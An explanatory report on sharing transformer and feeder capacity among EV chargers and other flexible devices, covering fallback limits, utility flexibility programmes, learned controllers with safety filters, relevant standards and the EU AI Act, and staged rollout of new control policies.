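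From May to October 2018, the 54 chargers served 10,415 sessions and delivered 92.8 MWh. Up to 47 cars were connected at once and could have drawn 315 kW at full power. But the average weekday session lasted about six hours and delivered only about 9 kWh, which takes less than an hour and a half at full power. So many chargers can share the transformer because charging can be delayed or slowed.

It also means that the transformer's limit may seldom have been the tightest one. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with the site's charging data from September 2018 and found that a 70 kW transformer would have met more than 99% of the demand. The limit on each group of eight chargers was stricter, since three cars at full power draw 96 amps on an 80-amp line. The program had to hold back charging there even on a moderately busy day.

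The comparisons with other schedulers are simulations too. With ideal chargers and batteries, and a transformer cut to 30 kW, the optimised schedule did up to 14.1% better than a rule that serves the earliest departure first. Coarse charger settings removed much of its advantage. The best evidence for ordinary operation is that others adopted the system. By May 2021, PowerFlex, a company founded to sell it, had installed more than 4,600 chargers at over 200 sites.

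In the 2018 version, a program in the cloud calculated the schedule and an on-site computer passed it to the chargers. By 2021, the developers preferred to run the control program on site so that it could continue through an internet outage. An on-site program still cannot lower a charger's maximum if the radio link to that charger breaks. If the charger keeps its last setting, the computer has to count that much current as used until contact returns, and not give it to another car.

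A low default rate would give further protection. At Caltech, a car receives only 8 amps until its driver registers the session in the app, and charging stops after 15 minutes without registration. If all 54 chargers fell back to 8 amps, they would draw about 90 kW. Each group of eight would draw 64 amps, and the busiest of the transformer's three lines would carry about 280 amps. All the limits would hold without any communication, provided other equipment on the same lines left enough capacity.

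### Changing limits in Australia and Germany

South Australia has so much rooftop solar that exports can raise the local voltage too far around midday. SA Power Networks, the state's distribution company, offers new solar customers a flexible export limit, usually between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase. The company calculates limits from the expected state of the local network and publishes them for five-minute intervals. The customer's inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid, enforces the limit. These limits are operating envelopes in daily use, though they apply to power leaving the home instead of entering it.

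If the inverter loses its internet connection, its export limit falls back to 1.5 kW. The customer then loses income, and so has a reason to repair the connection. But the fallback protects the network only if there is room for 1.5 kW from every home that might lose contact. A transformer that can accept 100 kW of exports has room for at most 66 single-phase homes at that limit.

In Germany, by contrast, devices normally run without a special limit, and the distribution company intervenes when it finds a local grid overloaded. Since January 2024, section 14a of the Energy Industry Act has covered newly installed private chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW. The company may temporarily reduce their power, which Germans call dimming, but it must normally leave each device at least 4.2 kW. In return, it may not refuse or delay the connection because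 the grid lacks capacity, and the customer pays lower network fees. The rule does not affect lights, cookers and other household equipment.

The 4.2 kW minimum keeps cars charging, because a three-phase charger draws about 4.1 kW at its lowest permitted setting of 6 amps and would switch off under a much lower limit. The distribution company sends its command through a secure meter gateway and a control box to the device or a home energy manager, which carries it out. Some of these devices are set up to receive a regular signal from the control box and switch to a preset limit if it stops. A natural choice for that limit is 4.2 kW.

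Detecting an overload requires measuring equipment in the local grid, which many German grid companies are still installing. During a transition period, a company without it may dim devices preventively for up to two hours a day. This is more like following a timetable than controlling a cap, because it lowers the load at the hours when the company expects an overload but cannot respond to one at another time.

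### What a fallback limit can guarantee

If all the chargers on a feeder with 100 kW of headroom lose contact and fall back to 4.2 kW each, the feeder can support at most 23 of them, which together draw 96.6 kW. Twenty-five would draw 105 kW and exceed the headroom, even though every charger was working as designed.

With $n$ devices behind the cap, a fallback power of $p_f$ for each and a lowest expected headroom of $H_{\min}$, the condition is

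$$n\,p_f\le H_{\min}$$

This is the same condition as for dividing the headroom in advance, because devices that lose contact return to fixed individual limits. If household load leaves only 80 kW on a winter evening, 19 chargers fit. The number $n$ must include every device that could be running, and it grows whenever another household installs a charger, so a fallback that was safe with twenty chargers on the street can become unsafe without any change to its software.

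On most evenings, not all 25 cars charge at once, but one failed mobile network or aggregator server can cut off every charger on the street during the cheap hours, when most of them are in use.

A partial outage can also leave too little power for the chargers that are still connected. Suppose ten of the 25 chargers lose contact and the other fifteen still obey commands. The operator has to reserve 42 kW for the silent ones, which leaves 58 kW, or less than 3.9 kW for each of the others. If it must leave every device at least 4.2 kW, it cannot bring the total below 105 kW. The operator then needs a larger transformer, a lower fallback or an agreement that some cars stop charging completely.

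In Britain, chargers must remain able to charge if they lose their communication link, as BSI explains. This requirement gives priority to the driver but does not set a power level. If twenty 7 kW chargers continued at full power, they would draw 140 kW and exceed the same 100 kW of headroom by 40%. Chargers that stop when their permits expire would protect the feeder, but an overnight outage could leave every car on the street uncharged in the morning. A low fallback rate is a reasonable compromise only where someone has checked the chargers' combined draw against that feeder's headroom.

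If all the chargers resume full power when they regain contact with the server, they create a new peak. A random delay helps spread out their requests, but the server must still admit only as many as the headroom allows.

### Local peaks in Massachusetts

ConnectedSolutions, a programme in New England, pays customers whose devices reduce demand when the whole region's load is high. WBUR (2024) describes an event from 5 to 8 pm in which thermostats raised indoor temperatures by a few degrees, some car chargers slowed down and batteries powered homes. These devices and other such fleets in New England together reduced peak demand by 375 MW. Slides published by NASEO, an association of US state energy officials, list the programme's 2024 capacity in Massachusetts as 205 MW.

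A local grid does not always peak when the wider region does. National Grid and Eversource have therefore added a version called ConnectedSolutions+ for places where the local grid is under strain. It pays more and lets National Grid use devices somewhat more often, including at local peaks on Friday or Saturday evenings. National Grid uses customers' devices in 19 local projects, according to Utility Dive's *VPP value proposition expands to affordability, reliability and resilience* (2026). ConnectedSolutions+ and a separate scheme for larger businesses together have 7.2 MW of active or committed capacity, a small fraction of the statewide programme.

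Eversource started its targeted load management pilots in the summer of 2026. In Greater Boston, it wants to enroll about 2,800 devices, mostly in areas served by three substations, as Utility Dive's *Eversource launches targeted load management pilots in Massachusetts* (2026) reports. It can call events between 2 and 10 pm from June to September. Owners of home batteries can expect 40 to 60 events a year and earn up to $400 per kilowatt, while owners of home thermostats can expect only 10 to 20 events. If a substation were under strain on 50 evenings, thermostats would help on fewer than half of them.

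A second pilot in southeastern Massachusetts has the opposite aim. It encourages customers near one substation to charge cars and batteries between 11 am and 3 pm, when solar panels produce more power than the area needs. Eversource seeks 30 participants for car charging and 14 for batteries, so the pilot can show whether people take part but little about how a crowded feeder behaves.

In these programmes the utility requests a reduction in load, whereas a cap limits the total. Suppose a substation can carry 32 MW and the utility expects 33 MW, so it calls on devices that should save 1.5 MW. If the evening is hotter than forecast and the load would have reached 34 MW, the substation still carries 32.5 MW even if every device responds as planned. Opt-outs add to the uncertainty. The utility can enrol more devices than it expects to need, but it still needs live measurements to know whether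 the total is safe.

Utilities still lack those measurements in places. Martucci (2026) reports in *How National Grid, Eversource are using VPPs to solve local-level constraints* that executives said in November 2026 that utilities needed to see more of the loads and devices on their distribution grids. National Grid and Eversource call their virtual power plant programmes a "bridge to wires", meaning that flexible devices relieve the grid until a permanent upgrade is ready. A learned controller might choose better which batteries to use, but it would have the same gap in its data because it could not measure a transformer that has no meter.

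### Learned controllers on real equipment

In February 2023, a learned controller coordinated the heating of eight apartments for four weeks. *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination* (Gokhale, Tiben and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot, which the researchers ran with domX, a Greek energy management company. The controller was meant to make the apartments' total power follow a target, using only the heat that the buildings store.

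The learned part did not decide how much power the group should use. It ranked the apartments by how cheaply each could depart from its normal thermostat schedule. For each apartment $h$ in state $x$, a neural network estimated

$$A^h(x,u)=Q^h(x,u)-V^h(x)$$

The state $x$ contains the time, the outdoor temperature and recent room temperatures. $Q^h$ is the estimated energy the apartment will use over the day if the heating takes action $u$ now, either on or off, and then returns to the thermostat's rule. $V^h$ is the estimate if the heating follows the thermostat's rule throughout, so $A^h$ is the extra energy the apartment uses if the heating takes action $u$ first. The networks retrained every morning on the previous 30 days of data and needed no simulator or model of the building.

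An ordinary feedback controller then compared the group's power with the target every minute. It responded to both the current and the accumulated gap, calling on apartments in order of rank until the total was close to the target. A separate filter overrode any action that would take a room more than 1 °C from the temperature its occupants had chosen. Even if the ranking was poor, the controller still steered the total and the filter protected comfort.

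On each of ten days, the researchers sent the apartments two 40-minute test signals that stepped up and down. The median power followed the general shape of the target but fell short of it, especially at the second peak. Gokhale and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of apartments, which together had too little flexible heating.

They also looked at the ranking in a smaller test with two apartments. One usually had a higher temperature setting from about 5 pm, and the network had learned that starting its heating at 3 pm would take little extra energy. The other had a steadier setting, and the estimated extra energy was more than three times as high. The order makes sense, but the researchers did not test a random ranking, so their conclusion that the learned ranking is better than a random one rests on how plausible its choices look.

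The pilot involved no grid limit, so missing the target meant too much or too little heating power but did not overload a transformer. A feedback controller that hovers around its target would exceed a cap set at that level much of the time, so it would need a lower target or a hard limit on its commands. The division of labour could still suit a feeder well, with a learned ranking determining which cars wait and a simple calculation determining how many may charge.

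Researchers can test such a design on real chargers at the Caltech site. They can write a scheduler in the site's simulator and then, with the operators' cooperation, run the same program on the physical network through a system called ACN-Live. Others have already trained reinforcement learning agents in the simulator, but those results are only simulated. A live trial on one of the 80-amp lines would be demanding, because three cars are enough to reach the limit. The existing optimisation program would provide a fair comparison.

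Data centres have a similar problem when many computing jobs share a reduced power budget. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Emerald AI cut the power of a cluster of 256 graphics processors by 25% for three hours when demand on the grid was high. Users had marked how much delay each job could tolerate, and the software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs without slowing the others. It chose these measures using a model of how power affects each job, so the trial did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

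The reduced budget in Phoenix constrained the jobs, but it was a target set for the trial, not a feeder's physical limit. The cluster was also a small load for a city's grid. Like the trial in eight apartments, the Phoenix trial shows that software can steer the total power of real equipment for a short time. Neither trial put a learned controller in charge of a fleet that could have overloaded its own transformer.

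## What operators and regulators require

A company that wants to run a learned controller on a real feeder must comply with rules on electrical equipment, grid connections and, in some places, AI. Nearly all of these rules apply to one device, one customer's site or one company's procedures, so a fleet can comply with all of them and still overload the transformer its devices share.

### Power limits inside a building

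US rules for power control systems come close to requiring a safety filter. These systems measure the current at a chosen point and keep it below a set limit by adjusting loads, batteries or generators. They let homes and businesses add equipment such as car chargers while keeping their existing wiring, according to *Power Control Systems*, a fact sheet from the certification company UL Solutions.

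The 2026 National Electrical Code, a model code that US states adopt at their own pace, distinguishes energy management systems that prevent overloads from ordinary ones. Hofkin's *Article 130 Energy Management Systems* explains that all energy management systems need certification, but those that prevent overloads must be certified as power control systems under the UL 3141 standard. When such a system detects its own failure, it must move to a preset state that reduces the risk of overload. It may switch off the circuits it controls, but its failure must not trip the breakers of other circuits. A label on the equipment must show the system's limits, which only qualified technicians may change.

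According to the scope of UL's *Outline of Investigation for Power Control Systems* (2020), a power control system can also follow commands from an authorised outside company. A learned controller could therefore propose the charging schedule while the certified system enforces the limit, whatever the controller requests. In a car park with its own transformer, the certified system would do much of what a safety filter has to do. The standard does not cover the communication protocols for the outside commands.

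It also applies only within the customer's premises. In the electrical code, a "feeder" is a cable inside a building or site, not the utility's line in the street. Suppose ten houses share a 100 kW transformer, and each has a certified system that limits it to 100 amps at 240 volts, or 24 kW. If all ten houses draw their limit at once, the transformer carries 240 kW even though every system is working correctly.

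### Connecting solar panels and batteries

Equipment that can feed power into the grid must meet further standards. The main one in the United States, IEEE 1547, includes tests of a product's design, production, installation and commissioning, according to pv magazine's *IEEE publishes standard revision for interconnection and interoperability of distributed energy resources*. A companion standard, UL's *Standard for Inverters, Converters, Controllers and Interconnection System Equipment* (2021), covers the equipment itself. Both apply to individual products and connections, and IEEE 1547 does not cover a car charger that only draws power.

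The current edition of IEEE 1547 dates from 2018. IEEE's *Project Authorization Requests (PARs)* (2026) lists a revision authorised until the end of 2026. A recommended practice for gateways, which could link groups of devices to outside systems, was still in progress in April (IEEE, 2026).

Before connecting a new site, a utility may study the combined effect of the site and the equipment already on the line. This is the closest the usual approval process comes to examining a fleet. IREC (2024), a US organisation that works on connection rules, proposed that these studies account for export limits and for each site's operating profile, which states its power limits and can include the hours when they apply. Profiles could also help with learned controllers if equipment at each site enforces them, because the utility can then add up the limits without having to predict what any policy will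 do. When a policy only tends to follow its profile, retraining could change its behaviour and make the study wrong.

How quickly a limit takes effect also matters. In July 2025, a Massachusetts working group of utilities and industry agreed that customers' power control systems must have UL 3141 certification and respond within 10 or 30 seconds, depending on the size of the site and whether it has a backup relay (IIRG, *Substantive Topic 02 Summary*, 2025). The relay measures power where the site meets the grid and disconnects the site's generating equipment or the whole site if the power passes the agreed limit. It works independently of the controller, but it too enforces only a single site's limit.

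### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act sets requirements such as risk management, logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in electricity supply. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the supporting technical standards had been published, and it covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

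A learned charging controller may not count as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify. A briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), adds that the rules for infrastructure cover only organisations that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU law.

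These conditions could have odd results on a feeder. A policy that schedules charging to save money would probably count as an optimiser, even though it could overload a transformer. A learned safety filter sold to protect that transformer could be classed as high-risk, because its purpose is protection. If the distribution company is a critical entity and an aggregator on the same feeder is not, the rules could apply to a filter only when the distribution company uses it.

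The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) do not settle the matter. In their examples, a system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk if other equipment handles the core safety functions. By contrast, McCann FitzGerald lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution. None of the electricity examples involves a system that controls customers' devices. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

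High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald explains. Operators who regularly retrain their policies will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

### Inventories, records and tests

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit, though it is so far only an inquiry. Electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The regulator will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for AI governance, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Its concerns include misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The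 inventory could show which utilities have handed control of customers' devices to a learned controller, but not whether those devices operate safely together.

Poor records are one reason utilities have not used AI more widely. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back broader use. In one expert's judgement, most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Utilities are also reluctant to go first. *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts, 2026), a podcast with guests from the utility PG&E and from Microsoft, opens with a joke that every utility wants to be third to try a new grid technology.

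Investigators need records from the whole fleet to reconstruct a feeder overload. In the earlier example of two chargers that start at the same moment, each charger's own log would show a correct reading and a sensible decision. An investigator would find the fault only by aligning both logs to a common clock. For a learned controller, the records should also include the policy's version, its inputs, the commands it proposed, any corrections by the safety filter and the power the chargers actually drew.

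Public programmes offer some places to test such systems. By August 2027, each EU country should have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. These sandboxes are not specific to energy. In the United States, a government-funded project by EPRI tested adaptive protection, which adjusts relay settings as grid conditions change. The researchers first connected real hardware to a simulated grid, then demonstrated two schemes in the field, one on a feeder and one in a microgrid (a small local grid).

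Those tests did not involve a learned charging policy, but the same kind of laboratory could connect real chargers and a real safety filter to a simulated transformer. Engineers could then freeze a meter reading, cut the communication links or add a second aggregator without risking anyone's power supply.

### What a fleet's safety argument has to show

Equipment certification covers only part of what an operator needs to know. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper mainly about generative AI, treats assurance as a property of the whole system in use. It recommends giving a system more autonomy only if every safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response and someone responsible for acting. On a feeder, the signal could be a transformer meter reading, the response a cut in charging power, and the responsible party the distribution company's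 control room.

The table lists six claims that an operator would have to support before relying on a learned controller to share a feeder cap.

| Claim | What existing rules cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is right | A qualified person sets the limit for a site's wiring | The headroom at the utility's transformer |
| Measurements of the total arrive in time | One site's power control system responds within a set time | The combined load of all the sites |
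| The limit holds for any policy | Certified equipment enforces one site's limit | Commands that affect many sites at once |
| The fallback is safe for all devices at once | One site moves to a prepared state after a failure | The sum of all the sites' fallback loads |
| Aggregators cannot use the same headroom twice | Nothing in the equipment or AI rules described here | Every feeder that aggregators share without fixed limits or a common ledger |
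| The operator introduces updates in stages | Only technicians can change a certified system's limits | When and where a new policy starts running |

A fleet can fail even if each part meets its own requirement, because delays add up. Suppose a transformer meter reports once a minute, the aggregator's server takes 10 seconds to respond, and each site then takes 30 seconds to reduce its power. An overload that starts just after a meter report can last 100 seconds. This delay matters less if chargers have to reserve power before they start.

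### Several aggregators on one feeder

Suppose two aggregators each control ten 11 kW chargers on a feeder with 100 kW of headroom. Each aggregator's gate registers 100 kW available and starts nine chargers, so together they draw 198 kW. Each gate would pass a test on its own. A live reading from the transformer would not be enough to prevent the overload, because both aggregators could still claim the same spare power before the reading changed.

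Fixed shares of 50 kW each prevent this, but they leave capacity unused, just as fixed limits on individual chargers do. Each aggregator could run only four chargers at full power, although the feeder has room for nine.

A common ledger would let either aggregator use the spare power. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, proposes a similar hierarchy, with one coordinator above the aggregators' controllers and the devices below them. That hierarchy is meant to help balance supply and demand across the wider grid, but a coordinator in the same position could also reserve power on each feeder. It would have to cover every aggregator on the feeder. Customers who charge without an aggregator would need their own limits or would have to be counted as uncontrolled load.

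Alternatively, the distribution company can set a limit for each customer instead of each aggregator, as operating envelopes do. This works whoever controls the devices, and it makes it easier for customers to change aggregators. When each aggregator has a share, the old aggregator has to release a customer's power before the new one can use it, or both may count it for a while.

### Introducing a new policy in stages

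A staged update has to show how chargers behave together without risking an overload at a transformer that many of them share. Suppose an aggregator controls 1,000 chargers of 7 kW each, with twenty behind each of fifty transformers. Updating one charger behind each transformer is a cautious start, because a faulty policy can add at most 7 kW to any transformer's load. This stage can expose chargers that ignore commands or fail to charge cars, but it would reveal little about what happens when twenty neighbouring chargers run the new policy and respond to the same signal.

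The next stage could therefore update all twenty chargers behind a transformer with at least 140 kW of headroom. The transformer would stay within its cap even if every charger switched on at once, so engineers could safely measure how closely the chargers' loads move together. They could also send this group unusual prices. The update would reach transformers with little headroom only after this stage, a few at a time.

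The safety filter should stay the same while engineers replace the policy. Replacing both at once would remove protection they had already tested and make it harder to tell which change had caused a problem. Engineers also need a quick way to restore the old policy and should check that the old policy still suits the current fleet.

### Is existing grid protection enough?

Grids have fuses, relays and circuit breakers that cut off dangerous currents whatever the policy does, and a simple fuse needs no data connection or grid model. Distribution companies have relied on this equipment for decades without knowing when customers would switch on their appliances, which is a reason to question whether a fleet of chargers needs a much stronger safety argument.

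The heat from short overloads is also often harmless. *Evaluating the Thermal Impacts of Inadvertent Export on Service Transformers* (Schweitzer and Wall, 2024) reports calculations for 168 combinations of normal load, overload and duration. The overloads lasted 2 to 30 seconds and reached up to 2.5 times the transformer's rating. The transformer aged faster than its rated pace only when it was already fully loaded before the overload. In the worst case, it aged about 50 minutes in 25 minutes. As far as heat is concerned, these results support a response time of 30 seconds instead of the 2 seconds that some grid operators had recommended.

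The calculation used data for a 52 MVA transformer, which is far larger than one that serves a street. Enphase, which makes solar and battery equipment, had asked for the study. Schweitzer and Wall also assumed that the transformer has time to cool between overloads, and a badly coordinated fleet might not allow that. If chargers repeatedly switch on and off together, the load could alternate between 90% and 150% of the rating every 30 seconds. Heating in the windings depends on the square of the current, so the equivalent steady load is

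$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2+1.5^2}{2}}\approx 1.24$$

or 124% of the transformer's rating. Each overload is short, but the transformer heats up as if it were continuously overloaded.

Fuses can act too late in such cases. A fuse must let ordinary peaks through, so it cannot blow as soon as the load passes the transformer's rating. If a fuse can carry 150% of that rating indefinitely and a fleet keeps the transformer at 140% all night, the fuse stays intact while the insulation ages, and the problem may go unnoticed. Fuses also don't prevent low voltage at the end of a line.

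When a fuse blows, it cuts off everyone it supplies, including households without a car or battery. The backup relays in Massachusetts disconnect only the site that exceeded its limit. But they do not trip when every site on a street is within its own limit and only the total is too high.

Protective equipment can also become less reliable as customers connect more solar panels and batteries, which is why EPRI developed its adaptive schemes. Electronic limits can provide some of this protection. UL 3141 includes a version of the power control system that can replace a separate breaker on a circuit if it passes the tests for that role. An ordinary learned policy has not passed such tests, so it still needs separate protection.

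Existing protection is a good last defence against fire and destroyed equipment, but a poor way to enforce a feeder cap every night. The electrical code already applies a stricter standard inside buildings, where a failed power control system must not cut off circuits it does not control. An equivalent standard for a street would require that a charging software failure never black out the neighbours, so something would have to reduce the chargers' power before the fuse blows.
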